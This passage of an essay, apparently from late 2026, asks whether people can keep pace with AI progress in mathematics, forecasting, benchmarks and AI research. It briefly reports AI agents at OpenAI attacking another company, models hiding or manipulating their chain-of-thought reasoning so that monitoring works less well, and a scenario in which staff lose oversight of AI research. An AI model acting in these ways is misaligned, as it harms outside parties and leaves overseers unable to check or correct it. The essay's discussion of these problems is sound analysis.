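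They can save most of that time by choosing carefully what to read. If the five specialists read only seven of the thirty papers, the proportion that interested Buzzard, they need 22 weeks instead of 96, with each reader spending 40 hours on a paper. If Lean has already checked those seven, one careful reader per paper might be enough, which would cut the time to 11 weeks. Choosing the seven also takes time, and someone who looks only briefly at a badly written paper can easily miss an important idea in it.

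But OpenAI announced three more major results on 26 October, only 20 days after the big release, rather than waiting 11 weeks. In November, Anthropic released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers and related patterns. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI then both released proofs on a single day that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Having two proofs gives people more reason to believe the result but doubles the amount they have to read.

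Earlier that month an AI had proved a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote about the proof because the conjecture bore his name, but said he could no longer write about every major result. He also recalled an attempted proof from 2019 that turned out to be wrong, an example of how mathematicians had to sort good proofs from bad ones long before AI wrote any.

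### Could AI explanations speed up understanding?

In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed training AI on long proofs like those contestants write at the International Mathematical Olympiad. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. He thought AI could not yet solve such problems under contest conditions. The following month, OpenAI reported that a model had reached the gold-medal standard, with three former medallists grading its answers. Tao's forecast was wrong, but the shortage he described is real, and checking research mathematics takes much rarer experts than grading an olympiad does.

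Tao has also shown how Lean can help people work together. In 2024 he started a project to settle about 22 million questions about which algebraic laws imply which others. Lean checked what volunteers sent, so nobody had to vouch for them. If five specialists divided up a long machine-written proof in the same way, none of them would need to worry that another had missed an error, but they would still have to explain their parts to each other.

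OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases and money for workshops on major AI results. AI systems could also explain proofs to readers, and mathematics suits this better than most subjects. A confused reader can ask why an assumption is necessary, or what the argument looks like in two dimensions instead of twelve. If the answer is that a lemma fails without the assumption, the system can give a counterexample for Lean to check. This makes wrong explanations easier to catch than they were for the engineers and debate judges in earlier experiments.

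But Lean can't check everything in a good explanation. If an AI system says that the main idea of a proof is to divide a fluid into layers, no computer can confirm that this is the *main* idea. AI systems can also be wrong about each other's work. The mathematician in the ACS essay asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and it called the manuscript "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Someone without the expertise can't tell which model to believe.

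The clearest sign that people understand a result is that they can use it. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is encouraging in this respect. Scientific American reported that Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, in commentary requested by OpenAI, wrote that no previous AI-generated proof had "come close" to its standard. By August, OpenAI said the disproof had already inspired further developments in mathematics and computer science. That is fast, but this was a single result that got a lot of attention, and few of the 372 families will get as much.

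ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted, called the October release the start of a process and said people would need time to understand the work and connect it to existing mathematics. Nothing in 2026 refutes Sullivan's weaker claim, that people will understand eventually. But his claim that people could follow events *as they happen* already looks doubtful for mathematics, unless people learn to read such proofs much faster or companies publish them more slowly.

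### Who decides what happens next?

Mathematicians were also bad at predicting the pace. In September, OpenAI said that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and that the speed had surprised even its own mathematicians, who had the closest view of the model.

Some mathematicians then tried to finish before AI did. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists rushing to publish their own milestone result after hearing rumours of an AI proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge also hurried. People who fear that a machine will finish first have less time to write clearly, so their readers have even more to work out.

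People may no longer be choosing all the questions, either. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the solved problems were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. Setting problems, as Erdős did, has always been an important way for mathematicians to guide their subject.

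OpenAI tried giving outside experts a larger role in its results of 26 October. One result was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed claim about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Engadget reports that OpenAI asked a group that includes the people who proposed the hypothesis to examine and explain the result. Another result, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, has a 1,147-page proof. OpenAI gave it to five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. At five pages a day, each of them would need about 230 days to read it.

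The physicists can take 230 days because nothing terrible will happen in the meantime, but researchers who must approve a new method before the next training run starts can't wait that long.

### Fields without a proof checker

In most fields, keeping up would be easier in one way, but results would be harder to check. A biologist can't use Lean to check whether a drug is safe. She has to run a trial, and if an AI system sends her 372 promising drugs, she may not find out for years which ones work. She would be like someone reading the unformalised manuscripts, except that a mistake could hurt people.

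On the other hand, More's argument for a surge suggests that those trials would keep her from getting 372 *finished* results in one day. That argument hardly applies to theorems, because a proof needs only computing power and time to think.

AI research falls somewhere between the two, since many of its experiments need only computers. Its researchers would therefore face a flood of results similar to the one in mathematics. They can often confirm that a new training method raises a test score, but no program can confirm what matters most, that the resulting model will behave well in situations nobody has tested.

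## Forecasts, surveys and testimony from people close to the work

Forecasting records can show how typical the surprise of OpenAI's mathematicians was, because forecasters commit to a number and a date before anyone knows the answer. If being close to the work helps people foresee its results, experts should clearly outperform outsiders on the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares the predictions of AI experts with those of the public and of *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In 2022 it ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) later reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts in the subject had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that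 standard in July 2025, so anyone who had planned around either forecast would have been unprepared.

The institute now runs a standing panel, which it surveys about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year later. The median expert had left a 40% chance that AI would not do this within about fifteen years, though an early result doesn't make the forecast wrong.

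In late 2025 the median expert on the panel predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of tough programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The set had only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast was off by only about three. But the institute had found the same tendency in an earlier paper, which covered three other tests.

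The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public, using a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Some questions concerned METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, so knowing the subject made almost no difference. It made more difference to longer-range forecasts. Experts expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030 and the public by 2037, but superforecasters expected it by 2028.

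On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, nearly matching the experts' forecast for December. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since 24 February, eight weeks before the survey began. An Anthropic employee could therefore have given a better answer than the panel just by knowing what already existed, without being any better at forecasting.

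### How far apart the dates are

Forecasters disagree much more about *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. The institute set a demanding standard. An AI system has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

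In 2020, the typical forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the first general AI system about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 the forecast was about 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. It hardly changed between those two dates even though AI systems improved enormously, but forecasters may have already expected that improvement. Metaculus uses a different definition from the institute's, so the gap between 2032 and 2050 isn't all due to disagreement about the pace.

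Karger and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from individual experts' own uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement between experts. A government that asked how long it had to prepare would therefore get very different answers from different experts.

These surveys mostly cover what AI will be able to do, and provide little evidence on whether people will be able to follow it. The nearest question in the spring survey was whether AI would make people better or worse at making difficult decisions over the next twenty years. More than 58% of experts expected people to get better, compared with 37% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected people to get worse. METR and the institute also ran a pilot survey on automated AI research, asking how progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions (METR, 2025). The 8 experts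 and 10 superforecasters who took part were too few to show whether specialists foresee such a change better than anyone else.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of rapid change, has so far erred in the opposite direction. Published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, it is a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. It is also one of the most detailed accounts of how people at the cutting edge might fail to keep up.

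In the story's April 2027, people need several days to double-check what the newest AI system does in one. An older AI system helps them supervise it, which keeps their workload manageable, but the older system is less able than the one it supervises. By June most of OpenBrain's staff can't usefully contribute, and some don't realise this and get in the way by micromanaging. The best researchers still help with planning and with judging which ideas are promising, but the AI systems often reply to their suggestions with a report showing that they tested the idea three weeks ago and it didn't work. The researchers work in shifts around the clock and burn themselves out trying to keep up.

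By September the researchers "can barely follow along", and their role is roughly that of a board of directors overseeing a company. About 300,000 copies of the AI are running, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. While a researcher slept for eight hours, each copy would do as much thinking as a person does in 400 hours.

The staff lose the ability to check the work well before they lose all say over it, and some of them notice neither loss. The comparison with a board is a good one, because a board can still dismiss the chief executive but may not know when to do so if everything it knows about the company comes from the chief executive.

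None of this has happened, but the AI Futures Project has compared the scenario's more measurable predictions with events. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the real pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. At that rate, an event predicted for 20 months after publication would happen after about 31 months. In August 2026 the project revised the figure to between 70% and 90%, depending on what it counted, and used 75% as a working estimate. Neither grade covers the prediction about staff losing track, because its date hasn't come.

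The overall figure covers both overestimates and underestimates. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. The scenario also put the leading company's annualised revenue at $18 billion, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overestimated the coding score, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' revenue, guessing only about half the actual amount.

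The authors later decided that they had also overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. When they wrote the scenario, METR hadn't yet published the trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. Their corrected estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning of the scenario, most of a year earlier.

In 2026, by contrast, other people close to the work underestimated how much AI progress would speed up. METR's November report on Anthropic concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt,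 a researcher whose estimates other forecasters often use, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The scenario had AI nearly doubling the pace of research on software by the end of 2026, so it may be about on schedule here, although it measured something slightly different.

Researchers could probably follow work that moved twice as fast, but several of the people best placed to foresee the change missed it.

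People may not need to work at an AI company to forecast AI well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year before OpenAI hired him. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. While he worked at OpenAI, Kokotajlo had inside information but was limited in what he could publish, so the public lost a good forecaster during that time.

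The State of AI Report, an annual review, is more open about its forecasting record than most forecasters. It has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That record is hard to judge without knowing how likely each event seemed beforehand, because someone who predicted only near-certainties could get almost everything right without telling readers anything useful.

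### Tests that wear out

Keeping track of AI requires measuring what it can do, which is getting harder as it improves. The most widely quoted measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems a large set of tasks that people have also done, and sorts the tasks by how long the people took. AI systems usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to their success rate and finds the task length at which it falls to 50%, or to 80%. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a system with a five-hour horizon may finish in ten minutes a job that takes a person five hours.

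The table gives METR's figures for three models, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

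Between December and February, the horizon doubled at a 50% success rate but hardly changed at 80%. The intervals are so wide that chance could explain either result. For Opus 4.6, the top of the interval for the 50% horizon is more than 11 times the bottom. With horizons doubling every four months, that gap equals about 14 months of progress.

The trend also depends on which tasks METR uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days using the previous set of tasks. Although the models had not changed, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

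Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person half an hour were little harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone watching the chart during the easier stretch could have thought that AI was improving faster than it was.

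METR estimates the task length at which an AI system fails half the time. It calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in the spring of 2026. A reliable estimate requires plenty of tasks that the system fails. Once the system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on extrapolating beyond the results.

Longer tasks would solve this for a while, but they are expensive to make. Timing one person on a 160-hour task takes four working weeks, and METR would want several people for each task. With horizons doubling every four months, a set of tasks ten times as long would stay useful for about 13 months longer than the old one.

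A mathematics test became too easy about as quickly. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 exceptionally hard problems, and the best AI system solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, too high for the test to show whether the next model is better. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected many errors and reduced the set to 43 problems, but such corrections couldn't explain the difference.

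On 20 November 2026, METR published new results that included longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that AI systems were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

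This is encouraging for people who want to keep up, because much of a supervisor's job is judging what is worth testing. But METR can grade such work only by having its own experts read it, and a few dozen experts can't read very much. The abilities that matter most for keeping up are therefore among the slowest to measure.

### People who think the pace is exaggerated

Ramez Naam thinks the time-horizon chart has misled people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares it with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their companies. Real research is messier than a test a computer can grade, and AI systems manage much shorter pieces of it. The 80%-success horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or the METR trend would predict, so the gap was widening. Naam says the forecasters have been "stunningly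 accurate" in many cases, but thinks they should update now that real data exist.

Naam's figures have the same weakness as OpenAI's success rates, since staff choose which tasks to give the agents. He says little about Anthropic, which he complains hasn't released comparable data. METR's results on judgement support him, though. He could be right about tasks even if METR is also right that research at Anthropic has sped up, because a company could work faster by using AI for thousands of short jobs.

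If so, the people there would be better placed to keep up than the staff in *AI 2027*. An agent that is reliable for an hour needs someone to check its work about eight times in a working day, while one that is reliable for a month might not need anyone until it has finished. Shorter horizons are inconvenient for the company, but they make its researchers check regularly on what is happening.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people need to follow everything. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world at about the speed of electricity or the internet, for much the same reasons that More gave for expecting a surge. They expect people to spend more and more of their time controlling AI through audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. Someone can run a factory safely with such controls without understanding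 every machine in it.

Their argument, like More's, is more convincing for the wider economy than for an AI company's own research. It also depends on effective monitoring, and at OpenAI in July, monitoring took a week to reveal that agents had attacked another company. Kapoor told reporters in November that he welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that AI did badly at them. But he said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

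In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about this kind of AI, disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. He may well be right, since it presumably falls short of the institute's definition. But people can have trouble following a system that isn't as good as they are at everything. AlphaZero could play only board games, and grandmasters still had to study its moves to understand their purpose.

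Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagrees with the other company heads more about policy than about how far AI will go. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports his claim that superintelligence was already "in sight". But in September 2026 he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. He seems to think each company can judge for itself when it can no longer keep up.

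### What insiders say about their own understanding

In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the company's large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. As the systems get more capable, the results become harder to interpret and the systems' abilities harder to judge. He compares research on how the systems work to neuroscience, in which scientists discover many small mechanisms but can't fully describe what the whole brain does.

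Pachocki is most specific about monitoring. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish what the model writes there, so that training doesn't directly encourage the model to hide anything. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning at all.

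*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by outside researchers, measures the change he mentions last, using tasks that a model has to complete without a written chain of thought. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that Astra, which came out in September, probably manages 15 to 40 minutes, so a forecast for 2030 may have come true within months. However, their tasks were almost too easy for Astra, and the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

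Pachocki says that Astra is much better aligned than the model before it, meaning that it is more likely to do what people would want, and he hopes to make chains of thought easier to monitor again. He doesn't claim that people have already lost track, but he believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he says the main difficulty in automating AI research is doing it "in a way that keeps people a part of" the process. OpenAI is still trying to automate its research because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

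Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on a pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The plan makes sense only if people can still understand the work when they have enough access and time. METR's November report is some evidence that outsiders can, since METR's staff reached conclusions about Anthropic that they hadn't expected. However, hardly anyone else could check those conclusions because of the redactions.

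Both men have a stake in what they say. The Economist suspected that some of the grandest claims about AI "may be made with at least one eye on marketing" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Warning that a product is almost too powerful to control also advertises it, and Anthropic sold shares to the public that autumn. Rules that slow everyone down may also suit the companies already in front. But Pachocki gained little by admitting that OpenAI's main way of monitoring its models is getting worse. Customers and regulators would rather hear the opposite, so that part of his essay deserves more weight than his general remarks about machine intelligence.

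Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later ran Tesla's work on AI, had no such company to defend when he changed his mind about coding agents in 2025. In October he said that AGI was still about a decade away, and that agents had been little help with an unusual program he had just written. In December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He thought he could be ten times as powerful if he learned to combine the tools that had appeared in the past year. The two remarks are compatible, since programming can change completely long before AI matches people at everything. His view of agents may also have been right in October and out of date about two months later, because AI companies released better models that autumn.

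People's sense of whether they are keeping up can be wrong. Karpathy felt behind, but he was comparing himself with what he might do with the new tools, and he understood the situation well enough to know what he had to learn. The developers in METR's 2025 trial felt that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. An experimenter could test whether someone is keeping up by asking her to predict which of twenty new tasks the latest system will complete, and then running the system. Researchers at AI companies could take such a test every month, and they would learn more from it than from being asked how they feel.
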